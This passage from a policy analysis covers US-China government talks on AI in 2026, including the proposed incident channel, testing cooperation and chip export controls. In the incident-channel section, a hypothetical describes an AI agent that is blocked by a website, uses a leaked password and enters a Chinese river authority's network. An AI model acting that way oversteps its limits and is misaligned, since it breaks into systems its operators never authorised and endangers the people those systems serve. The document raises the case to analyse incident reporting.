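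The two scholars who commented in Global Times said more. Zhou Mi, of the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, thought the talks on AI could help the two sides find shared interests despite their frictions, creating openings for practical cooperation and preparing for later work. Zhou spoke on the day of the meeting, so the comment expresses a hope for the talks and doesn't show that participants found shared interests or planned later work.

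Wang Yiwei, of Renmin University of China, grouped AI safety with issues such as climate change, treating AI more as a common danger than as an industry. Wang also proposed regular mechanisms but did not explain who would take part or what they would exchange. Readers could at least check later whether the mechanisms had been set up.

### Missing details

The only risks the reports identify are misuse in general and harm to children. They mention no working group on AI, no timetable and no date for a further discussion, and neither host has published a proposal. A usable proposal could be short. For example, it could commit two named institutions to compare, by the following spring, how they test models for the ability to help with cyberattacks, and specify which results each would keep private. Gu may have offered that much detail at the dialogue, but Xinhua's paraphrase does not include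 it.

The published remarks on AI also don't mention chips, export controls or military uses, the subjects that divide the two governments most. It would be surprising if nobody raised them, since Xinhua describes the discussion as candid and the participants had come partly to hear each other's worries. More likely, state media chose not to quote those remarks.

It is also unclear how much technical knowledge the participants had. MacCarthy and Schonander want delegations to government talks on AI to combine senior officials with technical experts. Singer would also draw on the companies' expertise, while keeping their commercial interests in mind, so that discussion stays close to the actual risks. None of the ten identified participants is reported to work at an AI company or laboratory. But Xinhua describes the American visitors as influential in technology, among other fields, so the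 30 or so whose names are unknown may have included specialists.

No published remark from the dialogue mentions the two governments' own plans for talking about AI, which is perhaps the oddest omission. In May, the presidents had agreed to start official talks on the subject. According to Kevin Rudd, whom CCTV interviewed for its October report, the two sides had also agreed in principle that month on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue was supposed to pass ideas to official diplomats, and these plans gave it an obvious place to send them.

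## What have the two governments themselves agreed on AI?

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They traded complaints, announced no agreement, and held no second round while President Biden was in office.

The one concrete commitment of that period came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make, since neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision, and it included no means of checking compliance. But it was clear about what it covered, and both governments included it in their own accounts of the meeting. Some later announcements on AI are unclear about what they cover, missing from one government's account, or both.

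### The agreement of May 2026

AI talks returned to the agenda at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Four days after Trump left, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo announced this only in reply to a question at a daily briefing, and the White House had left AI out of its list of summit results two days earlier.

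Guo said that the two countries should promote the development of AI and improve its governance, two goals that Chinese officials usually mention together. Guo did not mention a channel for incidents. If the two sides had agreed on one in principle that month, as Rudd told CCTV, they did not make it public until September.

Early reactions to the summit differed. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits it with helping to put AI on a more pragmatic footing. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of views from specialists in US-China science and technology published by Stanford University's DigiChina project, introduces the new channels for consultation as having "uncertain promise". The caution was reasonable, because four months passed before officials held a session on AI, and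 the August dialogue took place during that time.

### The session in New York

The session took place during trade talks in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit. He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, called it the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", the regular trade talks then in their eighth round. The Global Times headline, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), leaves out the reference to the trade mechanism, although the two governments had already discussed AI at the Geneva talks more than two years earlier.

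Neither government has published an account of what the negotiators said about AI. The session got one sentence in a briefing otherwise about tariffs and investment. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", the same words Xinhua had used for the August dialogue.

More is known about what the Americans wanted. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026, Axios) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, focused on setting up a channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) says the United States proposed an alert system for incidents that count as national security threats. That would have set a rough threshold, but the wording both governments published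 a week later does not include it.

Holding the AI session within the trade talks let the two governments use an existing mechanism that met regularly and involved people who could get a decision from their presidents. But finance and commerce ministries are not obvious places to find people who test AI models or defend computer networks, and a quarrel over tariffs could hold up AI work that has nothing to do with trade. It isn't clear whether the AI dialogue will stay within the trade talks. China's list of outcomes from the state visit puts the trade consultations and AI under different items, which might mean that Beijing regards them as separate.

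### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late the following night. About seven hours later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released its own version, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of its eight items.

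The American wording below comes from *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), a Korea Times article by the South Korean news agency Yonhap that quotes the passage on AI.

| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese list of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
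| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both sides agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of AI | No such agreement; "AI" throughout |

The two texts are similar enough to suggest that officials negotiated the passage together. Both promise talks and a channel, with the stated purpose of exchanging views. Neither commits either government to limiting, inspecting or disclosing anything.

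The clearest conflict is over the name. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, and has said that all US documents will use the new term. The White House says Xi agreed to it. But official Chinese texts from that week still use "AI", as did Xi in the meeting and Wang Yi in a briefing afterwards. Xi may have agreed that Americans could use whatever term they liked, or the White House may have mistaken a polite reply for agreement.

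The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as a synonym for AI, so the name usually makes no difference. But AI researchers normally reserve the word for systems far more capable than any human. If an ordinary coding assistant damaged a hospital's records, an American official who didn't want to report it could argue that the agreement covered only "SI incidents". That argument would be weak, but a shared definition would rule it out.

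The American phrase "by November" allowed for a session before that month and the Chinese "in November" did not, but the difference is smaller than it seems. Yonhap took the American date to refer to the presidents' expected meeting in Shenzhen that month, which would fit both phrases. The word "next" matters more because it implies that an exchange had already taken place, presumably the one in New York. If so, the governments had begun the AI Dialogue before they announced it.

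Wang Yi made two claims about the summit that do not appear in the AI passage of the fact sheet or in the Chinese list of outcomes. In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), a Xinhua report on his briefing, he says that both presidents wanted the countries to use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other", and that they agreed to work together to prevent its misuse and abuse. Gu Minde had spoken in similar terms in August.

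Xi's own words in the meeting were more tentative. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes him as saying the two sides "can continue AI dialogue" and together guard against misuse. This sounds like a proposal, which Wang then reported as an agreement. Trump may well have accepted it, but no American text confirms that he did.

### Trump's reluctance about guardrails

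At the September summit, Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. He said this during an unusually public argument about the technology. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from the American AI company Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had then called for stricter regulation of the most advanced models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that such regulation would require cooperation with China, but also warned that China must not become the dominant AI power.

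According to an International Business Times account reposted by ChinaTechNews, Trump at first dismissed fears that AI threatens human survival as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, and Chinese officials and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to keep the United States ahead. It also reported that the rhetoric had cooled by the end of the visit.

Trump's position is consistent with what he agreed to. Talking to Beijing and keeping a line open for emergencies don't restrict what companies can build, so a president who dislikes regulation can accept both. But his position does limit what American negotiators are likely to offer next. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, stated this limit when he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports.

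Beijing wants the wider governance that Kratsios rejects. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun whether the new dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. In Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo answers that China is willing to continue the exchanges but supports the United Nations as the main channel. Beijing therefore sees the dialogue as one part of a larger system of governance, while the Trump administration wants to keep it separate from any such system.

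### The incident channel

In the published texts, the governments agreed only to set up a line for communicating about AI incidents. Bessent later said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The warning would therefore come from the country where the model originated, which makes sense because the developer will often be the first to know what its system was told to do.

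Three things remain undefined in public:

- who would staff the line at each end;
- how serious an incident must be before a government reports it;
- what the reporting government must disclose, and what the other must do in response.

Officials may have settled some of this privately. Governments have good reason not to publish contact details, and an exact threshold would show each side how much the other could leave unreported. But companies would need to know roughly what to report to their own government, and no guidance for them is publicly known.

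A hypothetical case shows how the gaps would matter. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent overnight by having it build a flood forecast for a river in southern China. The agent needs water-level readings, but the river authority's website blocks it after a few hundred requests. It then finds a working password in code that a contractor left online, logs in to the authority's internal network and copies the readings. That network also controls the sluice gates. The agent leaves them alone, but an engineer in China notices that someone using an American server has been inside the network for forty minutes.

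This is plausible, because OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian government portal in June happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company reported no evidence that its model had opened any individual's records.

The company finds the login the next morning. Nothing is broken, and nobody meant any harm. Neither government's published text requires the company to tell anyone, and Washington can't warn Beijing about a login it hasn't heard of. If the company does report it, American officials have to decide whether it is serious. The test that the United States proposed in New York was a threat to national security, and some copied water levels would probably not meet it. Chinese officials would probably consider a foreign login serious because the network can flood a valley. Without an agreed threshold, Beijing could take Washington's good-faith silence as a sign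 of guilt.

If Washington decided to send a warning, the obvious people to call would be Chinese trade officials, because the Treasury did much of the negotiating and the session in New York was part of the trade talks. Those officials would have to find the river authority, which by then might have handed the matter to the security services. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so a line staffed only in office hours would almost never have someone at both ends. A duty officer on each side, with a list of whom to wake, would solve most of these problems.

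The warning then reaches the right person, who has to decide whether to believe it. American spies caught in the same network might offer the same excuse. The Chinese side would want the agent's instructions, a record of its actions, and confirmation that the company had switched it off. The company might refuse, since the record would show how its agent got past the block and how capable the model was. Beijing has no known duty to acknowledge the message or to delay retaliating while it checks.

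The case is harder if the model is Chinese. Many leading Chinese models have downloadable weights, so anyone can run a copy without the developer's knowledge. If a criminal in a third country used one to break into an American agency, Beijing might learn of it from the news. It is unclear whether that would count as an incident involving one of China's "own" models, and even if it did, Beijing would have little to report.

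Even a vague channel would help somewhat in the flood case. A call before any accusation would give Beijing a reason to look for an innocent explanation, and the company's records could follow later. The call would be much less useful if it came after Chinese investigators had traced the server themselves.

### The Cold War hotline

Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes, that Washington and Beijing have not agreed which incidents call for a warning or what should follow one, so either could mistake a technical fault for an attack. LaRoche also cited the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War as an example of how rivals can communicate. Berkowitz notes that others have compared the new channel to the "red telephone" of that period.

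Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the Cold War hotline, a teleprinter link, in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Their memorandum specified the route and the equipment, and it required each government to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. It set no threshold for using the line. The two governments had no duty to report incidents until 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation.

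By that standard, the lack of a threshold is forgivable in a channel a few months old, but it is harder to excuse that the governments have not announced any staff or equipment, because the superpowers settled those questions at the start. As late as November, Bessent was describing the channel as something the governments were setting up.

The analogy also has limits. Nuclear weapons belong to governments, which keep count of them, and a detonation is hard to miss. But private companies build and run most advanced AI models, which can do damage that nobody notices for weeks. A duty modelled on the 1971 agreement would therefore also need reporting from companies to their governments, which the nuclear version didn't require.

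The 2023 balloon incident is also a warning about the duty to respond. When the United States shot down the alleged Chinese spy balloon that February, its defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined, according to the Pentagon. In the September list of outcomes, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", which might help. That item does not mention AI, but the people covered by the memorandum could well have to handle an AI incident that touched a military network.

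### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on United States-China Relations in New York. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes these passages from his prepared remarks.

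Testing before release was the most substantial item that either government had mentioned in public, but Bessent was describing what Washington expected. China's published summary does not list testing, and no Chinese official is on record as agreeing to discuss it. If both countries tested whether new models would help a user design a pathogen, for example, their testers could compare the kinds of questions they ask and how they grade the answers without handing over any model. Each would then have a better idea of how reliable the other's tests are.

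Much of the rest of the speech was meant to lower expectations. Bessent said the two sides "should harbor no illusions" about their differences and that their interests would not always coincide. He also said the United States wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple", that is, to reduce its dependence on China without cutting off trade.

Bessent also changed the agreed description of the relationship. In September both governments had written of a constructive relationship of strategic stability based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". "Respect" was new since May, and Wang Yi had taken it to include respect for each country's core interests. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that Bessent spoke of a constructive relationship based on "balance and reciprocity" and attributed this version to both presidents. The change may only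 reflect a speechwriter's preference, but it would also suit a treasury secretary who cares mainly about the trade deficit and doesn't want to endorse Wang's definition.

### Shenzhen and the November exchange

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They took much the same positions on AI as before. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on its security risks and keep it under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also contrasts the two approaches.

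Trump was objecting to worldwide rules, while Xi was asking for coordination between the two countries, which Trump had already accepted in September. Despite this difference, the two governments could still run the dialogue and the incident channel.

It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for it, and no report of a separate session has appeared since. The presidents' conversation may have been the exchange, as Yonhap expected. If so, the governments kept to their timetable, but two leaders with a full agenda are very unlikely to have compared methods for testing models. Officials may also have met quietly on the sidelines. If no exchange took place, the governments missed the dialogue's first deadline.

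### Human involvement in military decisions

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called it one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in more than one way.

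Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He immediately added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later said that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first statement would cover a drone that picks its own target during a battle, but the last might allow machines to make every later choice once a general had approved the operation.

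"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer-generated list of targets is involved in the decision but has little control over it. But if Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement correctly, it would reach well beyond nuclear weapons. The Lima statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which a president might never have to make, whereas armed forces already use AI in ordinary operations.

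All the public evidence for the agreement comes from the American side. Xi's reported call for human control is consistent with it but concerned AI in general. It is unclear whether Beijing has confirmed a military understanding. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work. No published text shows which weapons it covers or how either side could check the other's compliance. Until one does, the agreement is best treated as Bessent's account of a conversation.

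In the same interview, Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. He also said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and he defended new limits on China's access to advanced chips. These positions are consistent with the agreement, since rivals can both want to prevent machines from starting wars. But they suggest that Washington sees Chinese AI as a threat to defend against, whereas Wang said the two countries should not guard against each other.

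### What is planned for Miami

The presidents expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Most of the known agenda concerns trade. Officials still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and Reuters expects the future of the tariff truce to come up at the meeting.

Neither government has announced an AI agreement for Miami. A wider agreement at the summit looks unlikely because the United States is the host and, as Stan reports, has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The two presidents could still use their own meeting to name the offices that will run the incident channel, or to publish the military understanding in wording both sides accept. Either step would be small and would not require Trump to accept regulation.

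### Judgments of the results

Few outside observers think the summits changed much. A Manila Times report, reposted as ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), called the Washington meeting "short on breakthroughs" and more pomp than substance, but counted the incident channel among the few actual results. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, had reached a similar verdict on the May summit in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), finding few major new deals and no change in the underlying competition. It expected later meetings to manage tensions, test commitments and limit risks. The AI agreements of September fit that forecast quite well.

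*Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, interprets Xi's talk of strategic stability as an attempt to prolong the trade truce, buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls. A dialogue on AI risks would support that effort, since it requires little from Beijing and gives Washington a reason to keep relations calm. Beijing may also have hoped that a dialogue would prevent tighter limits on chips, but Washington announced new ones three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

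Kevin Rudd regards the stability as only tactical, meaning that each government is keeping the peace because it currently suits its plans, and neither has given up its longer-term aims. The record on AI is compatible with this view, since both governments chose commitments they could easily drop and left out everything that would have slowed their own companies.

Tactical stability might still be enough for the incident channel, which only requires both governments to want to avoid a crisis over an accident when one happens. Comparing how each country tests its models would take more trust, because each side would have to reveal something about its methods and believe what the other side disclosed. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has suggested that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust between the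 governments could hinder it, EconoTimes reports.

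## Which kinds of AI cooperation are open to two rivals?

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. This served American interests because an accidental Soviet detonation could have started a war. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites this as one of several cases in which rivals worked together on a strategic technology.

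It is hard to separate the parts of AI that are safe to share from those that are not. Developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers partly to make the models behave better, but this training also makes them more useful. A government that shares such a method to reduce a danger may also improve its rival's products.

### Four tests for joint work

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of joint research on AI safety. It could advance the most capable models everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do damage. They do not list the risk that a partner breaks a promise unnoticed, although much of the paper concerns ways to check claims. If the two risks about the pace of progress count as one and broken promises are added, a joint project has to pass four tests:

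- Does it reveal secrets? Researchers who want to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a power grid need to know the grid's weak points.
- Does it speed the rival's progress? A method for finding a model's worst abilities may also bring out its best ones.
- Does it give openings for espionage or sabotage? A partner who helps write shared software could hide a back door in it.
- Does it depend on promises that nobody can check? A country that holds back a dangerous model because its rival has promised to do the same loses out if the rival cheats.

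The importance of the second test depends on who is ahead and by how much. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the top Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with about 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). With a gap that small, Americans have less to give away, but even a small leak could erase their lead. Benchmark scores are a crude measure, though, because they tend to bunch together once most models can answer most of the questions.

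Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of research against the risks they identify. They judge that rivals would find it less challenging to cooperate on ways of verifying claims about AI systems and on shared protocols, meaning written procedures and good practice. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, so writing them together reveals little. Shared infrastructure, such as computers and software tools, is harder because a partner can put it to other uses. Evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, are also harder because some involve weapons or hacking.

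These ratings come from reasoning about each area, not from an experiment or a record of past projects. All 22 authors work at institutions in North America or Europe, so the ratings are probably a better guide to what Washington could accept than to what Beijing could. The ratings also exclude how much each kind of cooperation would achieve, and an area could be easy to work on mainly because little is at stake.

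### What the two countries' documents have in common

Two governments also need to want the same thing from a joint project. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared concerns in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. These included laws, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. Researchers read them in the original languages, sorted 430 quotations by risk or policy, and graded the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak.

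The documents overlapped strongly on two of eight kinds of risk: systems that fail to work reliably, and users being unable to find out how a system reaches its results. They overlapped moderately on five, including weak cybersecurity and "dangerous capabilities", such as helping someone make a weapon, and weakly only on privacy. They agreed less about remedies. They overlapped strongly on using AI to improve safety and on consulting companies, academics and the public, but only moderately or weakly on most other policies.

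The two countries thus agree most about ordinary product quality and less about the dangers that would most justify talks between governments. Their documents are fairly similar on chemical weapons, for example, but a Chinese standards committee added the subject to a draft in 2024 and removed it from a later one.

The American half of the comparison is now dated. Of its 189 quotations, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this and point to continuity in other areas, including export controls and a limited willingness to negotiate with Beijing. The grades also depend on the researchers' judgment. Two authors categorised each overlap separately and then settled their disagreements, but the team did not report how often the two had agreed.

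### Sharing methods for testing models

Some steps in testing a model are far more sensitive than others, which explains most of the apparent disagreement between the two papers. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss how to evaluate models for abilities that matter to national security, while Bucknall and colleagues put evaluations among the harder areas for cooperation. Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both papers.

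Suppose each country wants to know, before a frontier model's release, whether it would help someone with a biology degree make a dangerous pathogen.

| Step | What the two sides could share | What each should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the danger | The list of dangers each side tests for | Intelligence about who is trying to cause them |
| Write the tasks | The format, the skill assumed in the user, a few harmless sample questions | The real questions and answers |
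| Get the model's best performance | How long testers tried, and whether they had switched off the model's refusals | Techniques that make the model more capable |
| Mark the answers | The general marking scheme and the markers' qualifications | Any answer that would help make the pathogen |
| Apply a threshold | The score that counts as dangerous, and what the developer must then do | Scores of unreleased models |
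| Check the result | Whether a second team in the same country agreed | The model's weights, the numbers that make it work |

The real questions have to stay secret because they could guide someone who wants to make the pathogen, and because they stop working as a test if a developer trains a model on them, even by accident. Techniques for getting the best performance are sensitive because they also work outside the test. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which significantly improved its results on many tasks and later became part of how some developers run their models. Weights are the most sensitive item in the table because anyone who has them can run the model and train away its safeguards.

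An exchange about design and thresholds would therefore pass the first three tests fairly well. It does less well on the fourth, because a government could announce a strict threshold and then ignore it. As a partial remedy, both countries could run their evaluations on the same model with downloadable weights and compare the scores. Neither would have to hand over anything else, and a large difference would show that at least one evaluation was unreliable. The comparison wouldn't show whether either government applied its threshold to the models it cared about most. Americans could check Chinese models with published weights themselves, but Chinese testers could not do the same with leading American models whose developers keep the weights private.

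The two sides would first have to agree on what a test is for. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Chinese government think tank listed hazardous chemicals under banned content, alongside gambling and pornography. That kind of test checks whether a model says something forbidden. American tests of dangerous capabilities measure whether the model makes a weapon easier to build than an ordinary internet search would. A model could pass the Chinese test and fail the American one if it refused to name a nerve agent but helped a user fix a failed synthesis described in neutral terms.

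### Verifying compliance with an agreement

Bucknall and colleagues rate verification research as one of the easier areas for cooperation, but sharing research is much easier than allowing inspections. Two universities could design a device that measures how much computing power a data centre uses, even if neither country would let the other install it.

Suppose the two governments agreed to test any model before training it with more than a certain amount of computing power. Each would then want to know whether the other was running large training jobs in secret. Inspectors could visit data centres, but they would also see the chips, the cooling and the security arrangements. The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed planes over one another's territory, dealt with a similar problem by allowing only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. A device for AI could likewise report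 only whether a training job had crossed the agreed limit.

Bucknall and colleagues report that such devices are at an early stage and would have to resist tampering by the building's owner. A partner could also plant a flaw in a jointly designed device to cheat later, so they suggest publishing the design and paying outsiders to find faults in it.

Chip export controls also make cooperation harder. Several bills in the US Senate would tighten the controls, and one proposal would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to make sure nobody diverts them, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report. Chip tracking could both enforce the export controls and verify an agreement, so Beijing would have reason to suspect that an American proposal to monitor chips for safety was really meant to catch smugglers. No current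 rule would stop Washington from using the data for both purposes.

There is also little to verify yet, since neither government has agreed to limit its AI development. Developing verification methods is still worth starting early, because it takes years and negotiators tend not to make commitments they cannot check. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union tested methods for monitoring nuclear tests in a Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues credit with helping to advance arms-control agreements.

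### Defending against criminals and terrorists

Both governments have reason to fear private attackers, which is probably why Gu Minde's proposal in August centred on misuse. In the Brookings Institution podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, two American participants in an unofficial Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, draw on seven years of those talks to discuss shared concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. Bucknall and colleagues also mention earlier agreements between Washington and Beijing to combat money laundering through cryptocurrency.

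A warning about a criminal attack does well on the fourth test because the recipient can often check it. If American officials tell their Chinese counterparts that a gang is using certain servers to break into hospitals, Chinese engineers can look for those servers in the hospitals' records without having to trust Washington's motives. The warning also reveals little about how to build a model.

Such a warning could still reveal how the sender got the information, which might expose a source that an intelligence agency wants to protect. Warnings about software flaws are riskier, because anyone who learns of a flaw before the owners repair it can use it to break in. The safest order is for the software's maker to release a repair and for the governments to pass on the warning immediately afterwards, although waiting leaves some victims exposed for longer.

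Siddiqui and colleagues propose a larger project, in which the two governments would jointly keep advanced models out of the hands of dangerous private groups. In 2024 documents, both countries stressed the need to prevent theft of model weights. But many Chinese developers now publish their weights, so a terrorist group doesn't need to steal them. An agreement on theft would protect the most secret American models but do little about these Chinese ones. Beijing would be unlikely to accept a wider agreement that restricted publication.

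### Protecting children

Cox suggested this field in August. It is the least risky of the four, because it reveals little of strategic value and each country can do most of the work alone. The two countries still have a practical reason to work together, because AI-generated images cross borders easily. Siddiqui and colleagues found significant agreement on labelling AI-generated content so that people can trace its origin. They recommend that an industry coalition for content labels, which already includes leading American companies, bring in Chinese companies or set up separate talks with them. If an American platform could read the label that a Chinese image generator attaches, it could trace an abusive picture sooner. But people who make such pictures on purpose can use software that adds no label, so the benefit would mostly be in careless or casual cases.

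Even in this field, age checks are awkward because they require personal data about users, and privacy was the only risk on which the two countries' documents showed weak overlap. Chinese evaluators also put much of their effort into politically sensitive content, so a joint standard on "harmful content" could draw Americans into discussing censorship unless it listed each harm to children.

A modest joint project on children and AI could start soon and would give the presidents a result that parents understand. It would do almost nothing about weapons or loss of control, and because it would require so little trust, its success might not build much for harder subjects. Comparing methods for testing AI would offer more, and would still avoid the worst risks if the two sides discussed only test design and thresholds.

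### The chip restrictions of November 2026

The chip restrictions are a bigger obstacle to all four fields than any technical problem. The United States had already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent time on the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and train a model over the internet. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to limit such rentals. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

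The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires suppliers to obtain a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres already doing this have 90 days to obtain a licence. Suppliers also need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, although buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

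"Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, is rated at about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, which suggests that the bureau was trying to stop the training of advanced models without cutting off ordinary online business.

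The bureau argues that the rule is a "logical extension" of existing controls, because renting a chip gives a company much the same computing power as owning one. It fears that models trained on rented chips could help China's armed forces and intelligence services develop weapons, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation.

Washington's policy on the H200 was less consistent. Trump and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had arranged for the chips to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so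 far.

The first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent were reported on 21 August, four days before the Beijing dialogue. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Beijing was also approving imports case by case, and James judged that Nvidia had come too late to a market that Chinese-made chips already dominated. On 17 November, a day after the new rule, Nvidia said it would stop selling the H200 in China. Its acting chief executive did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

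The H200 arrangement weakens Washington's security argument, because a tariff does not make the chip any less dangerous to sell. Its defenders argued on commercial grounds, and Huang said that giving up the Chinese market would harm the American technology industry. But a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the limits on chip sales were open to bargaining and worth raising in any talks about AI.

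### The dispute over Chinese models

American complaints about China now cover AI models as well as chips. Bessent has spoken of dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights. The report's main examples, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and inventory.

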